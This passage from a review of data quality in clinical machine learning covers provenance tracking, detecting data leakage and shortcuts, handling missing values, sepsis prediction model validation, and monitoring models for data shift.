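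A simple summary of each code can reveal many of these changes. *Development and validation of an open-source pipeline* lists the first and last dates each code was used, the number of patients and results, and the lowest and highest values. If one troponin code ends in June and another begins in July, someone should ask the laboratory why. If the instrument changes but the code stays the same, the dates show no break, but the typical result may jump, as it would from 14 to 44.1 if the Nebraska hospital switched to the instrument used in Dallas. A plot of monthly medians would show the jump. Engineers need to make this plot before they shift the dates, because shifting each patient's dates by a different amount would spread a sudden jump over months or years.

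Albu and colleagues advise against correcting storage, linkage and conversion errors by hand. If a researcher corrects the training data one entry at a time, the live model will still receive data with the same kinds of errors. Code can apply the same corrections to both the training data and the live data.

### Images

Hospitals store scans in the DICOM format, which combines the picture with details of the patient, scanner and settings. Developers often convert them to NIfTI, a simpler research format that keeps the dimensions of the scan but drops most of the other details. After conversion, nobody can check from the files alone whether all the cancer scans came from one manufacturer's machines.

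Converting a CT scan to an ordinary 8-bit picture loses detail. A CT scan typically has about 4,096 levels of brightness and an 8-bit picture has 256, so about 16 levels merge into one. Developers can instead keep fine detail within a narrow band of brightness, but everything outside that band becomes plain black or white, so a setting that suits bone can hide a lung nodule. The lost detail can't be recovered unless someone keeps the original scan.

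In *The public cancer radiology imaging collections of The Cancer Imaging Archive*, Prior, Smith and colleagues (2017) describe unusually thorough checks on a public archive of 30.9 million images. Software looks for identical pictures filed under different patients, repeated image numbers and entries that break the DICOM standard. A curator looks at every image, partly to find names the scanner printed into the picture. The archive replaces real dates with modified ones and lets users download earlier versions of each collection. Its staff do not validate how the original hospitals collected the images.

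### Provenance and version control

Many of the errors above can be repaired only with a record of what the data looked like before they occurred, known as provenance. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson's software attaches a ledger to each result it changes, listing the old values and the reason for the change, so an analyst who disagrees with a correction can reverse it.

*AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from single results to whole models. It uses a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that describes each step as an activity with inputs, outputs and a responsible person or program. For a prostate scan, the record would include the original DICOM files, the conversion to NIfTI, the software and its version, the settings, and the resulting files. If an expert outlined a tumour, the record can also include that person's years of experience.

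The tool, AIPassport, collects much of this automatically. It tracks code versions with Git and data versions with DVC, and stores the settings and results of each training run in MLflow. Each file gets a checksum, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. If a conversion setting is later found to be wrong, the developers can identify which files and models it affected and rebuild them.

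Kalokyri and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a model that outlines prostate lesions, in a European project with more than 14,300 patients. They showed that it can record the steps, but did not measure whether the records help people find errors sooner. Developers still have to enter the model's purpose and risks by hand. The tool doesn't yet monitor models in use, and the team has tested it only on prostate imaging. They call the software open source, but at publication only project members could access the code.

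Provenance records also help to detect deliberate tampering. If an intruder changes a scan or a laboratory value, the file no longer matches its checksum. But an intruder who can also edit the log can replace the checksum, so hospitals should store the log where people who handle the data can't alter it. AIPassport uses MD5 checksums, an old method that lets an attacker prepare two different files with the same checksum. Newer methods such as SHA-256 aren't known to have this weakness. No checksum can reveal a change made before it was first calculated.

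### Checking a converted database against trial data

The most direct way to test a conversion is to compare its output with data that other people collected carefully for another purpose. Clinical trials are a good source because trained staff enter and check the data. The Centre Léon Bérard, a cancer hospital in Lyon, used data from one trial to test CONSORE, a system that French cancer centres developed to turn medical records, including free text, into structured data.

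Heudel, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *From data strategy to implementation to advance cancer research and cancer care*, compared data from CONSORE with data that research staff had entered by hand for a trial of 2,025 patients whose cancer had spread. CONSORE had the right tumour location for 98% of patients and the right tumour type, meaning its appearance under a microscope, for 96%.

These are good results for information extracted largely from text, but small error rates can matter for rarer cancers. The hospital's database lists 56,758 patients with breast cancer and 3,136 with pancreatic cancer. If the system had mislabeled 1% of breast cancer patients as having pancreatic cancer, about 570 of the 3,136 patients listed with pancreatic cancer would not have it.

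Heudel and colleagues also compared diagnosis dates and survival but did not publish the results. Those results would be especially useful because CONSORE's survival data depend on linkage. Of the 135,446 deaths in the hospital's records, more than 78,000 have a date from an automatic link to the national register of deaths. A wrong match could make a living patient appear dead.

The comparison did not cover treatments or patients whose cancer had not spread. It also left out blood tests, which the researchers describe as "almost unusable" until they have structured the results and matched them to LOINC codes. The hospital has more than three million biological test results.

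## Errors in analysis: unfit datasets, leakage and shortcuts

A correctly converted database can still lead to a bad model. Developers have to choose data that suit the task, split them into training and test sets, fill in missing values, and then train and test the model. Mistakes at this stage tend to raise the model's score, so developers have little reason to look for them.

### Measuring whether a dataset suits its task

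A model's score is an unreliable guide to the quality of its data, so *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the dataset itself.

Their method quantifies METRIC, the framework for training data that Schwabe and colleagues derived from 62 publications. METRIC groups the properties of a dataset into five clusters. The original version had 15 dimensions, several with subdimensions, and the 2026 revision has 26 dimensions in a single layer. Developers can measure 14 of these 26 mostly with numbers.

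| Cluster | Measurable dimensions | Example for a set of heart tracings |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | Accuracy, noisy labels, completeness | How much electrical noise do the tracings contain? |
| Timeliness | Currency | Are the tracings too old to resemble today's? |
| Representativeness | Class balance, granularity, dataset size, variety | Are there enough women? |
| Informativeness | Feature importance, informative missingness, uniqueness | Does any tracing appear twice? |
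| Consistency | Distribution drift, homogeneity, syntactic consistency | Do tracings from different groups of patients differ systematically? |

The other 12 dimensions, which include the credibility of the source and the relevance of the data to the task, require judgement.

Metric Hub is a public library of 60 metrics for the measurable dimensions. Each metric has a card with its definition, requirements and pitfalls. Many metrics need information that a given project lacks, so Becker and colleagues drew a decision tree for each dimension to help developers choose. In the tree for accuracy, developers who have a true value for comparison can measure how well the readings agree with it. Those who have only a reading from a blank sample can calculate the smallest amount the instrument detects. Those with neither use entropy, a measure of how irregular a signal is.

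### The PTB-XL test

Becker and colleagues tried the method on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 electrocardiograms (ECGs) from 18,885 patients. Each ECG records the heart's electrical activity for ten seconds. The task was to sort the recordings into diagnoses such as heart attack or normal. The researchers used the decision trees to select 16 metrics, then calculated them for the whole dataset and for three deliberately skewed subsets. One subset had 4,000 men and 1,000 women, one had 4,048 recordings from a single type of device, and one had 250 healthy recordings and 4,750 others.

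| Metric | Full dataset | Mostly men | One device | Few healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill number for sex | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Hill number for device | 5.59 | 5.13 | 1.00 | 5.04 |
| Imbalance between diagnoses (1 is balanced) | 3.59 | 3.24 | 4.41 | 8.77 |
| Average entropy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Age range in years | 298 | 295 | 278 | 290 |

A Hill number describes variety as a number of equally common groups. The published values match the formula 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is one group's share of the data. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women gives 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. One with 80% men gives 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47, and one with only men gives 1. The figure of 5.59 for devices means the full dataset is about as varied as one with five or six equally common devices.

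The age range is 298 years because the dataset records the oldest patients' age as 300 to make them harder to identify. These false ages also distort the average and the standard deviation, and a model that uses age as an input would treat these patients as 300 years old. A range check finds the problem immediately, and developers can then replace the false number with an age category.

Some metrics, such as entropy, are hard to interpret. Becker and colleagues chose the device with the highest average entropy of those they examined, so entropy was certain to rise. The mix of diagnoses and ages also changed with the device, so the more irregular signals may have come from the patients rather than the device.

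The team acknowledges that the method has no thresholds yet, so a Hill number of 1.47 is neither a pass nor a fail, and doubts that one threshold could suit every use. The method also cannot yet combine the 16 results into an overall score. The team could not measure label noise because many PTB-XL recordings were labelled by only one person, and the available metrics need labels from at least two.

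The test showed that the metrics change on skewed data, which follows almost directly from their definitions. Nobody trained models on the subsets to see whether the models performed worse. For now, Metric Hub is most useful for comparing versions of the same dataset.

PTB-XL also shows why good metrics don't make an analysis safe. The duplicate count was zero, but the 21,837 recordings came from 18,885 patients, so at least 2,952 recordings came from someone who already had another one in the dataset. Whether these repeat recordings cause harm depends on how developers split the data.

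### How common data leakage is

Data leakage occurs when a model has access during development to information it would not have in real use. The model then does well in testing but worse in the clinic.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) compiles 20 reviews from 17 fields that together found errors in 329 papers. One of these reviews, by Roberts and colleagues (2021), found problems in all 62 papers it examined on models that used chest images to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. Other medical reviews found errors in 48 of 71 papers and in 21 of 24. Some of the errors were not leakage, and the counts don't show how much each error raised a model's score.

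Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed research on predicting civil wars, in which several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed older statistical methods. All of these claims failed once the two researchers corrected the leakage, and nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. A reviewer therefore needs the data and the code, or at least a detailed account of how the developers separated the training data from the test data.

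### The same patient in training and test data

Medical datasets often hold many images of each patient. If developers split the images at random, most patients will have images in both the training and test sets. Suppose each patient has 13 images and a random 80% of all images go into training. For a given test image, the chance that none of the patient's other 12 images is in the training set is 0.2¹², or about 4 in a billion. Even if each patient has only two images, a test image's pair is in the training set 80% of the time.

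If images from the same patient appear in both the training and test data, a model can recognise the patient instead of the disease. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) explains that in microscope images of blood cells, a model can learn how a laboratory stained one patient's sample. On a public leukaemia dataset, entrants in the original competition had modest F1 scores, while later studies that split the data by image reported nearly perfect ones. The benchmark attributes part of that difference to patients whose images were in both the training and test data.

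Splitting by patient prevents this, and comparing the two lists of patient numbers shows whether the split worked. But a patient's data can also leak in less obvious ways. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) describes a study of 21 recordings of children's medical visits, in which two patients contributed two recordings each. The researchers gave a language model labelled examples in its instructions, leaving out the recording it had to judge but not the same patient's other recording. As a result, the examples for 3 of the 21 recordings included data from the patient being tested.

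The study also found a second route for leakage. The researchers trained another model on the language model's saved predictions, testing it on one patient at a time. In 3 of the 19 rounds, the language model had used a labelled example from the test patient to make the saved predictions for the training patients. Checking only the final prediction would not have revealed this. Choosing the examples and making the predictions again in each round, using only that round's training patients, prevents this leakage.

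### Preprocessing before the split

Developers usually prepare data before training, for example by rescaling measurements, filling in missing values or selecting the most useful inputs. If they do this on the whole dataset, the test patients influence the result. Albu and colleagues advise separating the test set first. Developers can then calculate averages and select inputs using the training patients alone, and apply the same averages and selections to the test patients.

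Leakage through rescaling is often slight, but leakage through input selection can make a useless model look good. Suppose a study has 100 patients, half of them with a disease, and 10,000 laboratory measurements that are pure noise. By chance, about 20 of the measurements will have a correlation of more than 0.3 with the disease. If the developers pick those 20 using all the patients' data and only then set aside 20 patients for testing, the chance correlations will hold in the test patients too, because their data helped to create them. The model will then beat guessing on the test set but not on new patients.

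One check for leakage is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis, including data preparation. The shuffled labels have no connection with the patients, so the average AUROC over many shuffles should be about 0.5. A higher average suggests leakage in the procedure.

### Overlapping public datasets

Splitting by patient within one dataset is not enough to prevent leakage if developers combine datasets that share patients or contain copies of each other's data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) examines three public collections of brain MRI scans that dominate research on classifying tumours. Published accuracies on them often exceed 98%.

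In the largest collection, which has about 7,000 images, 460 test images (28.8%) had a near-identical copy in the training set. In a second collection, 22.3% of test images had an exact copy in the training set. The first collection also contained 82.9% of the second, although papers had used the two as if they were independent.

Neither collection included patient identifiers. Vangala and colleagues recovered some by matching images to an older release that did include them. That release had 3,064 images from only 233 patients, and 95.5% of the test images they could trace came from patients who were also in the training set.

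A common way to find copied images, which reduces each image to a short code and compares the codes, can fail on chest X-rays because they all look broadly alike. With usual settings, it flagged 93% of the test images in a set that contained no copies. Vangala and colleagues instead shrank each scan to 64 by 64 pixels, calculated the correlation between every test image and every training image, and counted 0.98 or more as a copy. Raising the threshold to 0.995 reduced the count only from 460 to 432, which suggests that most of the matches were real.

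The team then trained nine types of network and tested them with and without the 460 copies. Balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across the classes, changed by only about 0.009. The original scores could still be unsound, because removing the copies leaves other images of the same patients in the test set and doesn't fix a flaw in how the collection was put together, described below under shortcuts.

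Leakage also occurs in digital pathology. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines benchmarks for models that interpret scanned tissue slides. Every patient in one benchmark's test set was also in the training set of another, and 83.1% of the second benchmark's cases were in both its own training and test sets.

Software can help find overlaps that nobody documented. *bioLeak* (2026) describes a tool for this and a case study on gene activity data. In all 20 repetitions, a careless evaluation gave scores 0.14 to 0.21 higher than a guarded one. The careless version had both inputs that gave away the answer and near-identical samples from different studies, so the gap can't be attributed to either error alone. The guarded version kept each study's data together, but some samples still had close matches in other studies.

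### Inputs that give away a doctor's suspicion

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health record software, offers a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%).

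*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of the model's success came from the actions of doctors who already suspected sepsis. Such doctors order blood cultures, antibiotics, fluids or a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The model used antibiotics as an input. The study covered 77,582 stays at the same hospital. Sepsis developed in 3,766 patients, and in 84.8% of those cases a doctor placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

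The researchers took the highest score from each stay and repeated the test with earlier and earlier cut-offs.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the Epic model was no better than guessing. Some of the drop reflects a harder task, since less is known about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores and patient history, with no information about orders. Between the last two cut-offs, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The Epic model's larger fall is consistent with reliance on doctors' behaviour, but the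 difference is modest.

Excluding inputs that became available after the moment of prediction prevents only some leakage. It would stop the model from using a blood culture result from the next day. But a prediction made at 10:05 could still use a blood culture order placed at 10:00, which reveals that the doctor suspects an infection. Developers also need to count only predictions made before the doctor acted, as Kamran and colleagues did.

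Even the formal time of sepsis onset can be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, the international standard that many models use as their label.

A late alert can still be useful if it makes staff act faster. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reports a study in which emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's warnings.

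### What the second Epic model changed

Epic began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021 and adopted the Sepsis-3 definition for it, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The original model was a form of logistic regression with fixed weights. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

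In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only predictions made before doctors' first relevant orders, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. It therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions.

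False alarms remained common, as only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at a threshold that caught 60% of cases. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital can't copy another's threshold. The study also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the patients met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The model gives no reliable score at that point.

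Doctors in that study could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that define sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) by running a retrained version 2 silently on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. The model's inputs still include medicines and procedures, so each hospital has reason to repeat this test.

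Dutta and colleagues also show why results by subgroup matter. In more than two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The overall figure was higher partly because the model could easily rank people with minor problems below the seriously ill. A hospital that wants alerts for admitted patients should judge the model by its results in that group.

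The choice of which prediction to count can also inflate a result. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested version 2 of the sepsis model, without retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays. They first used a common approach, which takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86.

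That method uses information from the future, because choosing the eight hours requires knowing when sepsis began. It also ignores false alarms earlier in those patients' stays. Patients without sepsis had less time to trigger a false alarm, since they typically stayed less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for those who developed it. When the researchers instead assessed predictions hour by hour, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

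The other two studies reported better results for individual predictions, with an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours in the Dutta study. Both used a locally retrained model, and they calculated the AUROC differently. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same point in their stay, which is a harder test for the model than comparing new arrivals with patients who have been in hospital for days.

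### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but has no medical link to the disease. Unlike a leaked answer, it can be present in every image the model receives, including in clinical use. The model's predictions become unreliable when the shortcut's statistical association with the disease changes.

Suppose developers combine 10,000 chest X-rays from a hospital that treats severe lung disease, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, with 10,000 from a screening clinic, where 2% do. The sites use different scanners, so their images differ in borders, brightness and printed markers. A model could use these differences to identify the scanner and give every hospital image a high pneumonia score, without using any information from the lungs.

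The 3,200 cases and 16,800 non-cases make 53.76 million pairs. The case scores higher in the 29.4 million pairs that match a hospital case with a clinic non-case, and the scores are tied in the 22.96 million pairs from the same site. The AUROC is therefore (29.4 + 22.96 / 2) / 53.76, or 0.76, although the model has learned nothing about pneumonia. A random split would not expose this, because both sites appear in the training and test sets in the same proportions.

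Calculating the AUROC separately for each site would expose this shortcut, because the model gives every patient at a site the same score and so has an AUROC of 0.5 at both sites. Developers can also calculate it separately for each type of scanner. This matters even within a single hospital, because staff often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to stand.

The largest of the brain scan collections merges images from three sources with different mixes of diagnoses. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model on properties of the image files that contain no anatomy, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings. It distinguished scans with and without tumours with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, about as well as some of the image networks.

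This doesn't prove that the networks used the same shortcut, because they received resized images without file sizes or compression settings. But traces of the source may survive in the pixels, for example in the brightness or the way the scan was resized. The test takes only minutes and shows how much the source reveals about the diagnosis. If a model without access to the anatomy scores almost as well as the network, the network's high score is poor evidence that it recognises tumours.

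Testing at an outside hospital is the usual check for shortcuts, provided that the hospital contributed no training data. In one pathology benchmark, the developers put no patient in both the training and test sets, but every test patient came from an institution that was also in the training set. Other researchers used a second brain scan dataset that was mostly a copy of the first. The same shortcut can also work at an outside hospital. If sicker patients everywhere have their X-rays taken on portable machines, a model that recognises the machine may do well at several hospitals and still miss pneumonia in patients who can stand. Separate results for each type of machine would show that weakness.

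### Filling in missing values

Most models need a value for every input, so developers have to handle missing values. Each method makes an assumption about those values, and whether the assumption is reasonable depends on why they are missing.

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Leave out patients with gaps | Patients with complete records resemble the others |
| Use the average | The missing values are typical |
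| Carry the last value forward | Nothing important has changed since the last test |
| Predict the value from the patient's other data | Patients who look alike in the record have similar missing values |
| Make several such predictions and combine the results | The same, but the method allows for uncertainty |
| Let the model treat a gap as information | Staff will skip tests for the same reasons in future |

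Suppose doctors test lactate in 40 of 100 patients and find an average of 3 millimoles per litre. The other 60 seemed well, and their true average is 1, so the average for all 100 is 1.8. Filling the gaps with the observed average would give 3 instead. If doctors had used heart rate to decide whom to test, predicting the missing values from heart rate would largely correct this error. If they had chosen by how ill patients looked, and nobody recorded that, the predictions would still be too high.

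Making several predictions is called multiple imputation. The developers create, say, five complete copies of the dataset, each with slightly different estimates in the gaps, and analyse each copy. The final answer is the average of the five results. Its variance, a measure of uncertainty, is

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B,

where m is the number of copies, W is the average variance within a copy and B is the variance between the copies' results. If W is 0.04 and B is 0.01, T is 0.04 + 1.2 × 0.01, or 0.052. The standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.23, which is the price of not knowing the missing values. With a single filled-in copy, the developers would report 0.20 and overstate their certainty.

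Version 2 of the Epic model treats most missing values as information. Decision trees can send patients with a missing value down whichever branch worked best in training. Dutta and colleagues made an exception for oxygen treatment, replacing missing entries with "room air". This assumes that staff record oxygen whenever they give it, which is sensible on most wards but wrong if a connection to the record fails.

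Imputation can also cause leakage. If a patient's kidney test result was 100 at 08:00 and 200 at 20:00, drawing a straight line between them gives 150 at 14:00, when nobody could have known that the value would rise. Carrying 100 forward is less accurate, but it uses only data that a live model would have. Some methods use the outcome to estimate missing inputs. This can improve estimates in a training set, but in a test set it gives the model information about the outcome it is meant to predict.

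Developers can check a method for filling in missing values by hiding some known values and seeing how well it recovers them. This checks the method only for the kind of patient who was tested. In the lactate example, hiding some of the 40 results would show how well the method fills gaps for patients who worried their doctors, but it would not check the estimates for the other 60.

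## Checking the data a model receives in use

A model can pass every test before launch and fail later because the data it receives have changed. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* lists unexpected variables, incompatible data types and inconsistent measurements among the faults of live data. For example, a laboratory system might start sending a potassium result as "4.1 (repeat)" instead of "4.1", and input software that expects a number would treat the result as missing. Laboratories also change reagent batches, analysers and sampling procedures, as *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* points out, so the same blood can give a different result.

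The patients can change too. *The silent trial* describes a model that assesses images of young children's kidneys, and its performance dropped sharply on new patients. These children averaged 35 weeks old, compared with 61 weeks in the training data, and their images looked different even after the same processing. Adding age and the side of the affected kidney to the model raised the AUROC only slightly, so the change in images may have mattered more.

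Doctors' ordering habits change. When a hospital stops a routine test, for example, a missing result no longer means that the patient looked well. An epidemic can change the mix of patients, the tests ordered and the staffing within weeks.

### Checks on one patient's data

Software can check each patient's inputs before the model runs. The simplest checks look for missing fields. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, a protocol for a trial after heart bypass surgery, describes such a check. If one of the most important inputs is missing, such as whether the patient has had a stroke, the software will not estimate the value. It will issue an "incomplete data advisory", lower its stated confidence and ask a clinician to review the case. The protocol has no results yet.

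Range and plausibility checks work on incoming data as they do on stored data. They catch errors such as a heart rate of 900, or a height of 190 centimetres combined with a weight of 19 kilograms.

A patient's data can pass these checks even when the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. One way to detect this is to measure how far the patient's values lie from those of the most similar training patients. Another is to use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress training cases and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar cases badly, so a large error suggests that the patient differs from the training cases. The model's own confidence is a weaker guide, because it can be very high even for an unfamiliar case.

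If the warning is strong enough, the model can abstain, giving no prediction and leaving the case to staff. If a hospital has 1,000 patients a day and the model abstains on the most unusual 1%, staff have to assess ten patients a day without it, and these may well be among the sickest. As with the image quality gates in eye screening, the right threshold depends on what happens to the cases the software rejects.

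Checks on single patients can't detect small errors that affect everyone, such as a new analyser reading creatinine 10% too high. Such an error appears only when someone compares results from many patients before and after the change.

### Comparing two groups of patients

A hospital can start by tracking simple figures, such as the share of patients without a potassium result or the share whom the model flags. These reveal within hours that a data feed has stopped working. But if the hospital tested each of 91 inputs separately, with a 5% false alarm rate per test, it would expect about five false alarms in every round. Separate tests can also miss a change in how inputs occur together.

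Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, avoided this by comparing the model's outputs instead of its inputs. Their model predicts every 24 hours whether a patient on a general medical ward will die in hospital within two weeks. It uses 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports, averaged over each day for up to six days. That makes as many as 546 numbers per patient. The method works as follows:

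1. Choose a reference group, such as patients from the training period, and a group of recent patients.
2. Run the trained model on both groups and keep only its predictions.
3. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much the two sets of predictions differ.
4. Test whether a difference that large could easily arise by chance.
5. Move the window of recent patients forward by a day and repeat.

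*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced the idea of using the model's outputs. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared this with other ways of condensing the inputs and found that it worked best, but the tests used small pictures of digits and everyday objects, not medical data. The Toronto team ran its own comparison on hospital records with artificial errors and chose model outputs plus MMD.

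In words, the squared MMD is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. If x₁ to xₘ are the reference predictions and y₁ to yₙ the recent ones, then

MMD² = [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / (mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums leave out pairs where i equals j. The function k scores the similarity of two predictions. Rabanser and colleagues use k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / σ), where σ is the median distance between predictions. Identical predictions score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart.

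Suppose the reference group has two patients with predicted risks of 0.1 and 0.2, and the recent group has two with 0.5 and 0.6. The median distance between predictions is 0.35. The similarity within each group is 0.97 and the average similarity between the groups is 0.63, so MMD² is 0.97 + 0.97 − 2 × 0.63, or 0.68. It would be close to zero if the two groups had the same distribution of predictions.

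To judge whether an MMD² value is large, the software can pool all the patients, then repeatedly divide them at random into two new groups and recalculate MMD² each time. If 4 of 1,000 random divisions give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.004.

### What the Toronto study found

Subasri and colleagues studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from January 2010 to August 2020. They trained the model on data up to 2018 and then simulated its use from March 2019, with a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time. They chose 14 days partly because the average hospital stay was just under two weeks.

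Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer well to academic ones. Among patients aged 65 or over, their AUROC fell by 0.05 at academic hospitals. The researchers suggest that differences in nursing home admissions and location may explain the gap. Adding more community hospital data to the training set steadily worsened performance at academic hospitals.

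When two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test in February 2015, the method detected no shift. At another hospital, it detected one shift in 2015 and one in 2018, caused by changes in how many tests doctors ordered for BNP (a blood marker of heart failure) and D-dimer. The paper is inconsistent about which change came first. After either change, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower.

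The paper doesn't explain the troponin result. One possibility is that troponin had little influence on the model's predictions, in which case comparing outputs would not reveal the change in assay. The result therefore doesn't show that a new assay is harmless for other models, particularly one that relies heavily on troponin.

COVID-19 caused no detectable shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but the rolling window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A yearly review that pooled all the patients could have missed it.

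Subasri and colleagues also compared a locked model, which nobody changes after launch, with one that they updated whenever the method detected a shift. They report that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, which is implausibly large. Even if the updated model had been perfect, the locked one would have had an AUROC of only 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet the model's AUROCs for the diagnostic groups in the paper ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. The main text doesn't give the absolute AUROC of either model, so readers can't resolve the conflict. The study is reasonable evidence that updating helped, but not of how much.

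The deployment was also simulated on past records, so no doctor received an alert and no hospital had to obtain fresh outcomes in time for an update. The team tuned the update settings, such as the p-value that triggers an update, but doesn't report checking them on a separate later period. It also filled some missing values with later ones, which can leak future information into a prediction.

### Shift as an early sign of trouble

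In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied whether changes in the data alone could indicate changes in model performance. They used 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019 from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Without training any model, they grouped the years by how similar their data were. They then trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital, and tested each model on every year.

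The data fell into two periods, 2008 to 2014 and 2015 to 2019. For one type of model, grouping the years by sensitivity gave almost the same split, 2008 to 2013 and 2014 to 2019. Models did best on years from the same period as their training data. The change between periods coincides with the hospital's switch from the ninth to the tenth version of the international disease codes, which mattered even though the researchers had merged both versions into the same broad categories. The death rate stayed stable throughout.

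The study covers 239,246 admissions, but its statistical evidence is thin because each year counts as one observation. The two groupings agree on 11 of 12 years, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. That calculation treats the years as independent, although neighbouring years tend to resemble each other. Other changes around 2014 could also explain the pattern. The database disguises dates, so an admission's assigned year can be off by one, though the main conclusions held when the team used three-year groups. The study supports checking old data for breaks before training a model on them. It did not test whether a live alarm would go off before performance dropped.

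### Harmless shifts and hidden harm

Detecting a shift in the data doesn't show that predictions have become worse. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, a detector that used chest X-rays and model outputs detected the first wave of COVID-19 after some delay, while the model's AUROC stayed stable. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested three common detectors on eight prediction tasks, using business records rather than medical ones. All three detected a shift in every task, but the size of the shift was almost unrelated to how badly the predictions failed (a correlation of at most 0.19).

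Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to separate harmless shifts from harmful ones. The hospital trains a second model to distinguish recent cases from reference cases. Experts then label the recent cases that this model separates most clearly from the reference cases, and the hospital compares those labels with the original model's predictions. This takes far less work than labelling every recent case, but it checks only the unusual ones.

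A model can also cause harm when its inputs don't change. Suppose a model correctly predicts 100 deaths among 1,000 patients, and a new drug then halves the death rate. The next 1,000 patients have the same test results and receive the same predictions, but only 50 die. The model now predicts twice the actual risk, and comparing its inputs or outputs with earlier ones can't reveal this. A new definition of a disease has a similar effect. *Causality matters in medical imaging* notes that when centres label the same image differently, developers may have to relabel some of the data.

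Hospitals can detect these failures only from outcomes, which accumulate slowly. If 3% of patients die, there will be only about 30 deaths among 1,000 patients, too few to detect a modest change. Hospitals therefore need both kinds of monitoring.

### Mistaking changed inputs for a changed disease rate

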